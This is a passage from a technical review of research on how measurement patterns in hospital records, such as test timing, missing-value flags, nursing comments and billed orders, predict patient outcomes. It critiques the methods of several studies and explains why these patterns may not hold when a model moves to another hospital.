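Much of timing's lead comes from the interval between tests. When the researchers used only one test per patient, which leaves no interval, the result or its flag was the best single predictor for 126 of 248 tests, and the hour or weekday was the best for 118. With two tests per patient, the interval was the best single predictor for 76 of 210 tests, ahead of the result (56) and the hour (47). The hour mattered more for readmission within 30 days, a shorter-term outcome. It was the best single predictor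 for 46 of 107 tests, while the result was the best for only 16.

The figure of 118 includes every test whose timing predicted survival better than its result did, however small the difference. Haematocrit and haemoglobin are closely related measures of red blood cells, and laboratories usually report both from the same sample. Yet timing was the better predictor for haematocrit and the result was better for haemoglobin, which suggests that at least some of the differences were small.

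Agniel and colleagues compared the timing of each type of test only with the results of that same test. A doctor, or a realistic model, would consider dozens of results together, along with the patient's diagnoses and drugs. They kept their models simple on purpose, to compare the two kinds of information on equal terms, and they warn that a more complete model of this sort might be useful only at the hospitals they studied. They also point out that some blood markers rise and fall over the day for biological reasons, so the hour of a test doesn't purely reflect staff behavior. Their study is good evidence that the timing of a test often predicts survival better than its result does, but it doesn't show that timing predicts survival better than all the hospital's information about the patient's physical condition combined.

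For 127 of the 210 tests, a model that used both the timing and the results did better than a model that used either alone.

### From illness to the amount of data

Agniel and colleagues had no separate measure of how ill each patient was, so they couldn't check directly that illness led to the extra tests. Rusanov and colleagues had one, because an anaesthetist had assigned each patient a health class after assessing the patient and drawing on sources outside the hospital's records, such as relatives. The researchers counted the days with laboratory results in the year before the anaesthetic.

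The sickest patients, in class 4, averaged 9.4 such days, compared with 2.9 for the healthy patients in class 1. The ratio of 5.05 mentioned earlier comes from a regression that adjusts for age, sex, diagnosis, type of admission and procedure. It is probably higher than the raw ratio of about 3.2 because many of the patients were pregnant women, who have frequent blood tests even when healthy. The amount of data rose steadily with class, with adjusted ratios of 1.47 for class 2 and 3.38 for class 3, relative to class 1. For days with medication orders, the ratio between classes 4 and 1 was 6.85.

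Anaesthetists also read the hospital record, so a long record may sometimes have led them to choose a higher class. Rusanov and colleagues didn't follow the patients afterwards, so their study links measurement to illness but not to survival. A quarter of the patients had no laboratory results in the year before their anaesthetic. The study's main lesson is that researchers who include only patients with enough data will tend to select people who are sicker than average, even before they train a model.

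### Missing and repeated tests in intensive care

Staff in intensive care measure everyone often, so measurement patterns might be less informative there. Sharafoddini, Dubin and colleagues (2019) examined this in *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles*, using 36 laboratory tests in MIMIC-III. For each of a patient's first three days, they recorded only whether each test was present or absent. The data covered 32,618 patients on the first day and 13,670 on the third, because the others had left or died.

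In one of the better results, a logistic regression using only these flags predicted death within 30 days of discharge with an AUROC of 0.68. The average AUROC across all models and days was 0.60 for the flags, 0.64 for a standard severity score called SAPS-II, and 0.73 for the two together. The flags therefore added information that the severity score lacked. It is less clear how much they add to the laboratory values themselves, because the paper's abstract gives a maximum AUROC gain of 0.04, while its main text gives an average gain of 0.05 and a maximum of 0.12.

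Sharafoddini and colleagues also let an algorithm choose the most useful inputs from the 36 values and 36 flags. They stress that more than 40% of the chosen inputs were flags, but flags made up half of the candidates, so this is slightly less than one would expect if values and flags were equally useful. By the third day, however, flags made up 60% or more of the chosen inputs. The researchers attribute this to staff giving nearly every new patient the same tests on the first day and becoming more selective once they know what is wrong. The flags are also not independent, because doctors order many tests in groups. One decision to check a patient's liver can change four flags at once.

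In *Healthcare processes of laboratory tests for the prediction of mortality*, Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2019) used the same database to study how often and at what hour staff did 12 tests in the first 24 hours of intensive care. Of the roughly 52,000 patients, 12.3% died in hospital. Adding a test's count and timing to its result improved the prediction of death for nine of the 12 tests. The gain was largest for glucose, where the AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.63, and there was almost no gain for albumin.

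The effect often ran in the opposite direction to the one Agniel and colleagues found. For 10 of the 12 tests, including the white cell count, mortality was lowest among patients whose samples were taken between midnight and 6 a.m. Zhang and colleagues suggest that checks at night may catch dangerous problems early, or that doctors may stop testing patients whom they expect to die. A simpler possibility is that local practice was to take routine blood samples from almost everyone in the early morning. A sample at 8 p.m. might then be more worrying, for example because the patient had just arrived as an emergency. Whatever the reason, a rule that treats a white cell count at 4 a.m. as a bad sign would work in Agniel and colleagues' dataset and mislead in Zhang and colleagues', although both come from Boston.

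Patients who had more tests didn't always have higher odds of death either. Compared with patients whose blood oxygen nobody measured, those with one to three measurements had about twice the odds of death, after adjustment for age, sex, type of admission and a score for organ failure. Those with more than 10 had 0.59 times the odds. Zhang and colleagues point out that staff may repeat this test because a patient's lungs are failing, or because it is routine for patients on a ventilator. They also suggest that close monitoring of potassium and glucose may help patients survive, but the data would look the same if staff followed a strict testing routine for patients who were likely to survive anyway.

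### What nurses add to the chart

Laboratory tests usually need an order, but nurses can take an extra set of vital signs or type a comment whenever they think it worthwhile. *Relationship between nursing documentation and patients' mortality* (2013) starts from the idea that nurses often notice subtle changes before any trend appears in the measurements, and that they show their concern by recording more than the rules require. (Researchers later built a warning system on this idea, described in Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*.)

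Collins and Vawdrey (2012), in *“Reading between the lines” of flow sheet data*, examined the records of 201 patients for the 48 hours before cardiac arrest in hospital. Nurses added 388 optional comments to the vital-sign charts, an average of 2.19 for patients who later died in hospital and 1.14 for those who went home. On general wards, patients with three or more comments were 1.27 times as likely to die before discharge as those with fewer (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.51). The risk of death did not differ between patients with at least one comment and those with none.

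In intensive care, where nurses usually recorded vital signs once an hour, patients whose nurses recorded oxygen levels more often were 1.96 times as likely to survive their cardiac arrest. The interval around this estimate is wide (1.06 to 3.59) because only 42 of the patients were in intensive care. Better monitoring may have helped those patients, or nurses may have had more time for them. The association could also be due to chance, because the researchers tested many associations in a small group.

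Every patient in the study had a cardiac arrest, so the study can't show whether charting predicts who will have one. Agniel and colleagues cite other research that found nurses recorded vital signs more often for ward patients who later had an arrest. Such a signal may not always give clinicians new information, since in 37% of the comments the nurse had written that a doctor or another senior clinician already knew about the problem.

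### Stopping the clock at the first complication

A study of charting can easily reverse cause and effect. If a patient's heart stops on the second day, staff will take dozens of measurements in the following hours. A researcher who counts entries over the whole stay will find that heavy charting "predicts" cardiac arrest, even if the patient's chart looked like everyone else's until the arrest.

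Ma, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Documentation-derived nursing process indicators and in-hospital outcomes*, studied 438 heart-attack patients at a hospital in Qinhuangdao, China, all of whom had a procedure to reopen a blocked heart artery. They counted nursing entries for the first 48 hours, but stopped earlier if the patient had a complication, went home or died, so that entries written after the first complication could not affect the count.

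Patients with a bad outcome averaged 5.59 entries a day, compared with 4.02 for the others. After adjustment for age, heart function, kidney function and other clinical factors, each extra daily entry was associated with 1.29 times the odds of a bad outcome (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.55). A clinical model's AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.76 when it also included the number of entries and whether nurses had documented heart-rhythm monitoring. The association was slightly weaker among patients who never needed intensive or coronary care, with an odds ratio of 1.22.

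Stopping the count at the first complication excludes charting that the complication caused, but it can introduce a different error. Nurses do several assessments when a patient arrives and around the procedure, so the first day usually has more entries than the second. If every patient has six entries on the first day and two on the second, a patient without complications averages four a day over the two days, but one who has a complication after exactly 24 hours averages six, even though nurses treated both identically. This could matter here because a quarter of the first complications came within 28 hours. A safer design would count entries over the same fixed period for everyone and include only complications that came later.

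It is also unclear what the study counted as a bad outcome. Ma and colleagues report 168 patients with one, which their methods section defines as death, another heart attack, a dangerous heart rhythm, shock or major bleeding. But by their own figures, at most 101 patients could have had any of these. The total makes sense only if it includes patients who stayed longer than seven days, as the abstract implies. At least 67 of the 168 would then have had a long stay but none of the listed events. The study is still useful for its attention to timing, but its evidence that charting predicts death or serious complications is weaker than it appears from the headline numbers.

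### More than a proxy for severity

In the previous section's causal graph, severity causes both frequent measurement and death. If severity were the only link between them, a good enough severity score would make the measurement pattern redundant for predicting death. Lee, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Exploratory analysis of novel electronic health record variables*, found a more complicated relationship at 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California. They divided 954,477 hospitalisations from 2015 to 2020 into about 84 million hourly records.

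The researchers used hourly records to follow care as it changed. Their inputs included the number of orders for a patient in each hour, the number of orders for intravenous drips, and the average severity of illness among all the patients in the same nurse's care. They used discrete-time hazard regression, which estimates the chance that an event will happen in the next hour if it hasn't happened already. They modelled death and discharge separately, for patients who started on a ward, in intensive care or in an intermediate care unit.

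Many of these inputs were strongly associated with death or discharge, but most did not simply track how ill the patient was. Many correlated only weakly with severity, and the relationship often changed over time. This is partly because a patient about to go home may need many orders for drugs and follow-up tests, and a nurse with several very sick patients has less time for each of them. Similarly, patients in MIMIC-III with more missing tests tended to have lower severity scores, but the correlation was only -0.32 on the first day and had weakened to -0.23 by the third, while the flags became more prominent among the chosen inputs.

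An input that correlates only weakly with a severity score may still reflect illness, because staff also respond to signs that the score leaves out. The part of the signal that severity scores don't explain could therefore come from unrecorded illness, workload, or preparation for discharge. Unrecorded illness would probably still predict death in another hospital, but a link that came from one hospital's staffing or discharge routine might not hold elsewhere.

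These associations also can't show whether a particular model relies on the measurement pattern. Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts death accurately from laboratory results. The Boston studies make it likely that the timing of those tests would predict death too, but the model may not use it. If the model's inputs are daily averages, they don't directly show whether a test took place at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. The model may still have learned to detect missing tests from the values that researchers used to fill the gaps. Researchers can check by changing the model's inputs and measuring how its predictions change.

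## Experiments with models that see only the measurement pattern

The simplest check is to train three models on the same patients: one on the measured values, one on the measurement pattern alone, and one on both. *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data* (Shi, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025) did this with 23,426 adults from MIMIC-III. The pattern-only model used only how often staff had recorded measurements such as blood pressure and creatinine, not the results, and it still predicted death much better than chance.

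### Death within twelve hours

Shi and colleagues divided the first five days of each intensive-care stay into 12-hour blocks. Their models predicted whether the patient would die in intensive care within the next 12 hours. The data covered 11 vital signs and 35 laboratory tests. The pattern-only model used the number of times staff had recorded each item. For vital signs, which nurses at the hospital chart about once an hour, it also used the number of hours without a reading. The values-only model used the measurements themselves and the patient's baseline characteristics, with the median in place of any missing number.

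| Inputs | AUROC | AUPRC | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values only | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Pattern only | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Both | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

These scores come from patients who were not in the training data. Shi and colleagues give the chance level for AUPRC as 0.019, so the pattern-only model's AUPRC was about five times chance and the values-only model's was about nine times chance. Adding the pattern to the values raised the AUROC by only 0.01, which was not statistically significant.

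All three models look worse when judged by log loss. If 1.9% of patients die, a model that gives everyone a 1.9% risk has a log loss of about 0.09, and none of the three did better than 0.17. They ranked patients usefully, but their probabilities were less accurate than the average risk applied to everyone. A hospital would have to recalibrate the models before using them to tell whether a patient's risk was 2% or 10%.

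Shi and colleagues also restricted the study to patients who had an arterial line, a thin tube in an artery that measures blood pressure continuously, at some point in their stay. Staff were probably watching nearly all of these patients closely, so a pattern-only model had less variation to use than it would across a whole hospital. However, the inclusion criteria don't rule out patients receiving comfort care, so some of the 0.76 may come from charts in which measurements suddenly drop off.

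### A whole hospital

Pattern-only models can score much higher when patients range from nearly well to dying. A 2026 preprint on test ordering uses 305,732 admissions from MIMIC-IV, only 21% of which included any time in intensive care. The researchers trained models on the pattern of test orders, on laboratory values and vital signs, and on both, then tested them on about 45,000 held-out admissions.

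| Outcome | Share of admissions | Ordering pattern | Values | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 2.4% | 0.905 | 0.932 | 0.934 |
| Sepsis | 8.6% | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.926 |
| Acute kidney injury | 27.6% | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.888 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 21.5% | 0.702 | 0.705 | 0.705 |

The last three columns are AUROCs for LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees. The type of model made little difference. With logistic regression, the ordering pattern predicted sepsis slightly better than the values did (0.902 against 0.897).

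The models reached these scores using only simple summaries of how often staff ordered tests. The researchers also trained a recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, on the number of measurements in each four-hour block. It predicted death slightly better than the summaries did (0.912 against 0.906), readmission slightly worse, and the other two outcomes about equally well. So knowing how the frequency of testing changed during a stay seems to add little to knowing the overall frequency.

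The neural network also had static inputs, which are baseline information that doesn't change during the stay. If the main models had these inputs too, the scores in the ordering and values columns would be more alike, because both would depend partly on the same information. This could explain why the two columns are almost identical for readmission, which may depend more on a patient's history than on what happens on the ward.

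The labels for kidney injury and sepsis depend partly on what doctors order, so the researchers checked whether the tests and orders used to define each label explained the ordering model's performance. Removing the creatinine counts reduced its AUROC for kidney injury from 0.835 to 0.833, and removing the flags for antimicrobial drugs reduced its AUROC for sepsis from 0.913 to 0.897. Both losses are small, but the kidney check is limited because doctors usually order creatinine in a panel with potassium and sodium, so the potassium count still indicates how often they measured creatinine. Removing inputs also can't correct a label that depends on whom staff tested.

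Removing the antimicrobial flags also lowered the AUROC of the values model, from 0.923 to 0.915. That model must therefore have contained some information about treatment, so its advantage over the ordering model is not due to physiology alone.

Many patients with sepsis already have it when they arrive, so some of the orders may be a response to it. The outcomes are also labels for whole admissions, so the 0.912 is not evidence that ordering patterns give early warning.

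Some of the preprint's other checks are more reassuring. The ordering model predicted death about equally well for patients admitted at night (0.916) and by day (0.901), so it wasn't just relying on a difference between night and day admissions. It also did well among patients with no recorded chronic disease (0.912), but many of them were probably chronically ill. This group made up 84% of the test set, and only 6.4% of admissions had diabetes on record, which is implausibly low for American hospital patients with a median age of 61.

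The researchers also quantified the combined model's uncertainty using conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible outcomes instead of a single one. For patients whose outcomes are known, the method takes the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome and finds a cut-off that 90% of these probabilities meet. For each new patient, the set includes every outcome whose probability meets that cut-off. The set should contain the true outcome for 90% of patients.

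It did so on average, but not for the patients with the most tests. In the quarter of patients with the fewest orders, the sets for death were right 99.2% of the time, but in the quarter with the most orders they were right only 74.1% of the time. The sepsis figures were almost the same (99.1% and 75.0%). About 2,900 of the most-tested patients had a set that left out their actual outcome. Since only 1,088 people in the whole test set died, most of those 2,900 must have survived. Choosing a separate cut-off for each quarter brought coverage for death to about 90% in all four. This repair is easy, but a hospital that saw only the overall coverage of 90% would not know it was needed.

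### Equally ill patients with unequal counts

Shi and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether staff measure equally ill patients equally often, which matters if a model predicts higher risk for patients who are measured more often. They estimated how many readings each racial group would have had in the first 24 hours if the groups had been alike in severity scores, age, sex, insurance and several other respects. Their method combines a model of the number of readings with a model of which group each patient belongs to. With enough data, the estimate is accurate if either model is correct.

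| Readings in the first 24 hours, after adjustment | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 34.2 | 32.8 |
| Blood oxygen | 30.6 | 28.8 |
| Temperature | 11.7 | 9.7 |

Hispanic patients had 32.4 blood pressure readings. The number of laboratory tests did not differ consistently between racial groups, but patients aged 65 and over had fewer tests than those under 31. The older patients also had more temperature readings (12.2 against 9.7).

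The adjustment may be incomplete because the severity scores also depend on how often staff take measurements. Both scores use the worst values over a period, so a patient with fewer readings can seem less ill than they are. If that happened to Black patients in this study, the real gap would be somewhat larger than the adjusted one, since sicker patients normally get more readings.

Suppose a model has learned that each extra temperature reading multiplies the odds of death by 1.05. A White patient has a predicted risk of 10%. A Black patient who is just as ill, but has two fewer readings, has a predicted risk of 9.2%. The difference is small, but an alarm set to go off at 10% would go off only for the White patient. In a model with dozens of counts, such differences could add up or cancel out. Shi and colleagues didn't compare their models' errors by race, and they say further analysis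 is needed to establish whether the gaps in monitoring help to explain differences in deaths.

Calculating an AUROC for each racial group wouldn't show whether the model underestimates one group's risk. In the test-ordering preprint, the ordering model's AUROC for death was higher for Black patients (0.925) than for White patients (0.888), but each figure measures only how well the model ranks patients within that group. If the model had underestimated every Black patient's risk by a fifth, their AUROC would still be 0.925. To detect such an underestimate, researchers would have to compare predicted with actual deaths in each group, or count how many patients in each group died with a predicted risk below the alarm threshold.

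### What a hospital bill reveals

Researchers differ on how much other information a model may use if it excludes measured values. At one extreme, *Utilizing timestamps of longitudinal electronic health record data* (Fu, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) proposed an algorithm that classifies clinical deterioration from only the time stamps of record entries. At the other, *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) used everything hospitals charged for on a patient's first day.

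The data covered 42.9 million admissions of more than one day, at 973 American hospitals from 2013 to 2018. A charge shows that a patient had a test or a drug, but not what the test found. One heart-attack patient's first-day charges included an electrocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, two troponin tests, aspirin, heparin and a bed with heart monitoring. A doctor could guess from this list that the staff suspected a heart attack. The charges also included two blood cultures and an antibiotic, so the staff were probably considering an infection too.

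A model given these charges and some information about the patient and the admission predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, a stay of more than seven days with 0.82, and readmission within 30 days with 0.71. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues compared it with a deep-learning model that Rajkomar and colleagues had published in 2018, which used full records, including vital signs, laboratory results and notes. That model reached 0.95, 0.86 and 0.77 for the same outcomes. According to *Behind the paper*, the Beaulieu-Jones team's summary of the work, the deep-learning model used an average of 217,000 pieces of data per patient, while the charges model used 120.

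Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe the two sets of scores as close, and conclude that models with similar scores may be "looking over clinician's shoulders". The difference between 0.89 and 0.95 looks larger when expressed as errors. The charges model ranks 11% of pairs wrongly and the full-record model 5%, which is less than half as many. The two models also had different patients. Rajkomar and colleagues tuned their model to each of two hospitals, while the charges model had to work across 973 hospitals.

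The charges model was also at a disadvantage because it used only the first calendar day. A patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. contributed half an hour of charges, compared with 24 hours of data in the full-record model. The charges also had no reliable order within the day. With full time stamps, a model of staff actions might have scored above 0.89.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues' AUROC of 0.89 doesn't come from staff actions alone. The inputs included age, sex, type of insurance, where the patient had come from and the specialty of the admitting doctor, and they report that models with only this kind of information already captured most of the signal. Older patients have a higher risk of death, and age doesn't depend on staff decisions. The charges also include treatments, which indicate more about a patient's condition than the number of blood pressure measurements does. Their model is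 therefore not strictly a pattern-only model, and its AUROC isn't directly comparable with Shi and colleagues' 0.76.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues' main example of the problem is troponin. A model can learn that an order for a troponin test makes a heart attack more likely, and that a heart attack makes death more likely, particularly in an older patient with other illnesses. Its predictions may be accurate, but the doctor suspected a heart attack before she placed the order that the model uses. If the result is normal, she may rule out a heart attack, while a model that has only the order still predicts a high risk. She might then order more tests to find out why the predicted risk is high, which would raise it further.

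They also tested the models on people admitted with heart attacks in 2018. A model trained on all kinds of patients did significantly worse on this group than a model trained only on heart-attack patients. This fits the idea that the general model had been using orders to infer each patient's disease. When every patient has had a heart attack, a troponin order no longer distinguishes between them, and what matters is how a patient's care differs from usual heart-attack care. But the result doesn't prove that staff behaviour is responsible. The same laboratory value can mean different things in different diseases, so a general model that used only physiology might also do worse in this group. The researchers identified the heart-attack patients from billing categories, so a hospital using a specialised model would need another way to identify them on the first day.

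Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues propose their scores as a benchmark that a model must beat before anyone claims that it can guide doctors. This is a useful test for a model that scores 0.88 with a full record, but as a general rule it is both too strict and too lenient. A model that used only the electrocardiogram might fail with a score of 0.80 and still identify patients whom nobody was worried about, while a model with all the billing charges and a few laboratory results might pass with 0.91 and give doctors almost no new information.

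They see better uses for models based on staff actions. Managers could use one to estimate how ill the hospital's patients are overall and plan staffing. It could also be used to check a model that reads scans. If doctors' actions suggest that a patient is at low risk but the scan model suggests a dangerous clot in the lungs, one of the two is probably wrong, and someone should look at the scan again.

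### A pre-registered test with a negative result

These experiments might suggest that clinical models mostly learn what staff already think. One research team tested that idea for sepsis models. They publicly registered the thresholds that would count as confirmation on 11 March 2026, before they had access to any data. Registering the thresholds in advance matters because a researcher can otherwise try several definitions of sepsis and several kinds of model, and report the combination with the most striking result.

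The main analysis used 65,241 adult intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, with Sepsis-3 as the label. The researchers separated biological inputs from "care-intensity" inputs, which reflect how staff order tests and treatment. They set four criteria, and the results met none. Biological inputs predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.901, and removing the care-intensity inputs from a model lowered its AUROC by only 0.003. Care-intensity inputs alone gave an AUROC of 0.660 with logistic regression, below the threshold of 0.70. The researchers concluded that sepsis models detect a real biological signal at a leading academic hospital.

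XGBoost, a different kind of model, scored 0.729 with the same care-intensity inputs, which would have passed. It can learn curves and combinations that logistic regression misses, for example that both very few and very many orders predict worse outcomes. The researchers were right to report a negative result, because they had named logistic regression as their main model. But 0.729 is the better estimate of how much information the care-intensity inputs contain, since that doesn't depend on which model they registered.

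The biological inputs may have had an unfair advantage. Patients meet the Sepsis-3 definition partly because of abnormal creatinine, bilirubin or platelets, so a model given those results may already have part of the label. The other part of the label depends on clinicians' orders, which would help the care-intensity inputs in the same way. The AUROCs of 0.901 and 0.660 therefore reflect how sepsis is defined as well as how it develops.

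The choice of sepsis definition can change the result a great deal. The researchers compared clinical definitions of sepsis with SEP-1, the definition that American regulators use to judge hospitals' quality of care. Of the patients who met at least one of the two definitions being compared, about 32% met both at the Boston hospital, and about 20% did in data from several hospitals. Two studies that each report an AUROC for "sepsis" may therefore be predicting it in largely different patients.

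In an exploratory analysis, the team repeated the removal test on 136,864 eICU stays. Leaving out the care-intensity inputs lowered performance by 0.076, about 25 times as much as in MIMIC. The researchers suggest that the signal is stronger in community hospitals than in an elite academic one. This is possible, but eICU differs from MIMIC in many other ways. It pools hospitals with different charting habits and different patients, so care-intensity inputs can help a model identify which hospital a patient is in. Missing software links in eICU also leave a model with fewer values, so the measurement pattern adds more.

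### Why the scores differ so much

The choice of patients probably explains most of the gap between 0.912 for sepsis in the test-ordering preprint and 0.660 or 0.729 in the pre-registered study, since both used MIMIC-IV. The preprint covers the whole hospital, where someone on a ventilator may have ten times as many measurements as someone waiting for a minor operation. A count of measurements can rank those two patients correctly without reflecting a nurse's worries. The pre-registered study covers only intensive care, where everyone has many measurements and a model has to find differences among people who are all very ill.

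The inputs also differed. The preprint's ordering model had antimicrobial flags, which are nearly part of the definition of sepsis. Its AUROC was still 0.897 without them, so they explain only a small part of the gap. Static inputs may explain some of the rest.

Among intensive-care patients, the scores are closer together. Shi and colleagues' 0.76 for death is close to the 0.729 for sepsis. Sharafoddini and colleagues used missing-value flags from the same database as Shi and colleagues and got a lower average of 0.60, but they predicted death up to 30 days after discharge, and a flag contains less information than a count. If nearly every new patient has a creatinine test, the creatinine flag is the same for almost everyone, while the number of tests may range from one to eight.

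Predicting death over a shorter horizon could raise or lower a model's score. Staff are more likely to have noticed that something is wrong when death is 12 hours away than when it is three weeks away. But close to death, they may measure a patient constantly because they are trying to save them, or hardly at all because they have stopped trying. A flexible model can learn that both extremes signal high risk, but a model in which risk rises steadily with the number of measurements will miss the risk to patients who are hardly measured.

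### Why removing the pattern costs so little

In all the Boston experiments, leaving out the measurement pattern lowered models' scores only slightly. The drop was about 0.01 for death in Shi and colleagues' study, 0.002 for death and for sepsis in the preprint, and 0.003 for sepsis in the pre-registered study. Yet models that saw only the pattern scored from 0.66 to 0.91. Both results are possible because the pattern and the measured values largely contain the same information.

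In the invented hospital from earlier, with 200 sick patients and 800 stable ones, the flag for frequent charting had an AUROC of 0.65 on its own. In two variations of this example, the model also gets measured values. In the first, it gets blood pressure, which is low in 80% of the sick patients and 10% of the stable ones, whether or not nurses chart them frequently. In the second, it gets laboratory results that perfectly separate the sick patients from the stable ones.

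| Values available | Pattern only | Values only | Both | Cost of removing the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blood pressure | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Perfect laboratory results | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The pattern is equally predictive in both rows. It helps a model that has only the blood pressure, because it identifies some sick patients whose pressure is normal. With perfect results, the model already has everything the nurses were responding to, so the flag is redundant. How much performance drops when the pattern is removed therefore depends on how good the other inputs are, and performance may not drop at all even if the pattern contains information.

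This may explain part of the difference between MIMIC and eICU, and it would also explain why the measurement pattern sometimes adds a lot. *Missingness-aware machine learning using routine laboratory data for distinguishing hepatitis from cirrhosis* (2026) describes models that separate these two liver conditions.

Adding missing-value flags raised the AUROC of the paper's three models from 0.754 to 0.841, 0.740 to 0.836, and 0.797 to 0.822. The informative flags included those for AFP and PIVKA-II, two markers that doctors use to look for liver cancer. Cirrhosis is a major risk factor for liver cancer, so a doctor who orders these tests may well have already concluded that the patient has cirrhosis, perhaps from a scan that isn't among the models' inputs. The flags add a lot of information because routine blood tests can't fully replace that conclusion.

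The values can replace the measurement pattern better than the pattern can replace the values. In Shi and colleagues' study, removing the values lowered performance by 0.10, ten times as much as removing the pattern. In the preprint, removing the values lowered it by 0.029 for death and 0.014 for sepsis. This asymmetry is good evidence that models with both kinds of input get information from physiology that staff behaviour doesn't supply.

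The "values-only" models still had some access to the measurement pattern, which weakens the evidence from comparisons with them. Shi and colleagues filled gaps with the median, and a flexible model can learn to recognize those filled-in values. Missing personal details can also reveal how an admission went. Marital status was missing for 16.4% of their patients who died and 6.6% of those who survived, probably because some were too ill to answer questions. In the preprint's test set, 9.4% of patients of unknown race died, compared with 2.3% of White patients. If a values-only model has inputs like these, some of the signal it appears to get from physiology comes from the measurement pattern.

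A model with both kinds of input may rely heavily on the pattern even if removing the pattern lowers the score only slightly. In these tests, researchers train a new model without the pattern, and the new model can learn to make up for the missing inputs. The preprint's researchers used Shapley values to divide the credit for the combined model's sepsis predictions among its inputs. The ordering inputs got between 18% and 41% of the credit, depending on the group of patients, although a model without them scored only 0.002 lower.

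*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* reports an even heavier reliance in a model that predicts events in the next 12 hours. In 42% of the periods in which the model raised an alert, the most influential input was metadata, most often the time since admission to intensive care. In another 23% it was a missing-value flag, usually for lactate. These inputs were all available before the event, but the presence or absence of a lactate result may still reflect what staff already suspected.

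When two inputs contain nearly the same information, a model can rely on either or both and get the same AUROC on patients from the hospital where it was trained. Which inputs it relies on may not affect its AUROC until charting habits change.

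## Experiments that add the pattern to the values and change hospital

Many developers deliberately include the measurement pattern in their models' inputs because it tends to improve predictions slightly at the hospital that supplied the data. Testing whether the improvement lasts at other hospitals is harder, because researchers need records from at least two hospitals and have to match variables that each one stores in its own way. The most detailed test so far took models from one Boston hospital and applied them at 204 others, where including the pattern no longer improved predictions but did little harm.

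### Missing-value flags in neural networks

In *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*, Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016) trace missing-value flags to a 1975 proposal by Cohen and Cohen. Their contribution was to use the flags in a recurrent neural network, which reads a record hour by hour and keeps a running summary of it. Their data covered 10,401 stays in the intensive care unit of Children's Hospital Los Angeles. The models had to identify which of 128 common diagnoses each child had from 13 measurements, such as heart rate, blood glucose and urine output.

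Nurses recorded vital signs about once an hour, but staff measured glucose only about once a day, so most hours had no glucose value. The researchers tried filling such gaps with either the last measured value or, more crudely, zero. They also included an hourly flag for each variable to show whether its value was missing.

Flags help logistic regression less than they help a recurrent network. The researchers had scaled every measurement to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a logistic regression gives glucose a weight of 2 and its flag a weight of 0.6. A missing glucose is entered as zero and adds nothing to the prediction, but its flag adds 0.6, the same as a glucose of 0.3 would. The flag therefore only replaces the zero with a better filler value, which is the same for every patient. A recurrent network can treat a gap differently depending on what came before it. In Lipton and colleagues' example,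 one patient's heart rate may be missing because he went for a walk, and another's because of an emergency.

| Model | Values only | Flags only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.724 | 0.692 | 0.727 |
| Logistic regression with hand-made summaries | 0.771 | 0.732 | 0.775 |
| Recurrent network | 0.813 | 0.783 | 0.825 |

These are average AUROCs across the 128 diagnoses, with zeros as the filler in the first and last rows. The network given only the flags did better than either logistic regression given the values. Adding the flags to the values raised the network's AUROC by 0.012.

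Even without flags, the network did slightly better with gaps filled by zero (0.813) than by the last measured value (0.806), although zero is a much worse guess at a child's heart rate. Lipton and colleagues suspected that the network learned to recognise the zeros as gaps. They concluded that developers might never be able to hide the pattern completely from a powerful enough model, which fits the theorem about imputation that Le Morvan and colleagues later proved.

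Flags alone predicted some diagnoses better than values did. The AUROC for kidney failure requiring dialysis was 0.904 with flags, 0.855 with values and 0.880 with both. But the test set included only about 25 children with that diagnosis, so this ranking could easily be due to chance. For bacterial meningitis, with about seven children, the AUROC with values was 0.443, which is worse than random guessing.

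The task also favoured the flags, because the models used each child's whole stay and physicians assigned the diagnoses during or after it. For example, staff know from the start that a child is on dialysis, and they choose tests accordingly. A model can infer the diagnosis from which tests they chose without providing any early warning.

### GRU-D and the age of a measurement

A flag shows that a value is missing now, but not how old the last one is. Che and colleagues made the age of each measurement an explicit input to GRU-D, a recurrent network that they published in 2018. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) still lists it among the practical tools for records with gaps. For each measurement and time step, GRU-D gets the value x, a mask m that is 1 if staff took the measurement and 0 if they didn't, and the time δ since they last took it. It uses the time gap to calculate a decay factor:

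γ = exp(−max(0, wδ + b))

The network learns w and b from the training data, and the "max" keeps γ between 0 and 1. The value that enters the network is then

x̂ = m·x + (1 − m)·[γ·x_last + (1 − γ)·x_mean]

If staff took the measurement, m is 1 and the formula gives the real value. If not, it gives a mixture of the patient's last value and the average in the training data, and the average gets more weight as time passes since that last measurement. Suppose a patient's last heart rate was 120, the average is 85, w is 0.2 per hour and b is 0. The formula gives 114 after one hour, 98 after five hours and 85 after a day.

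GRU-D applies a similar decay to its running summary of the record, so older information has less influence after a long gap. It also takes the mask as a direct input, which works the same way as Lipton and colleagues' flags.

The time gap therefore gives GRU-D two kinds of information. It shows how stale a value is, which matters in any hospital because a day-old heart rate is a poor guide to the present one. It also reflects whether staff thought the patient needed checking, which depends much more on local habits. The formula doesn't separate the two. Training sets w to whatever predicts the outcome best, which need not match how fast heart rates change, so a good score for GRU-D can come from either kind of information.

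### Twelve blood tests at Duke

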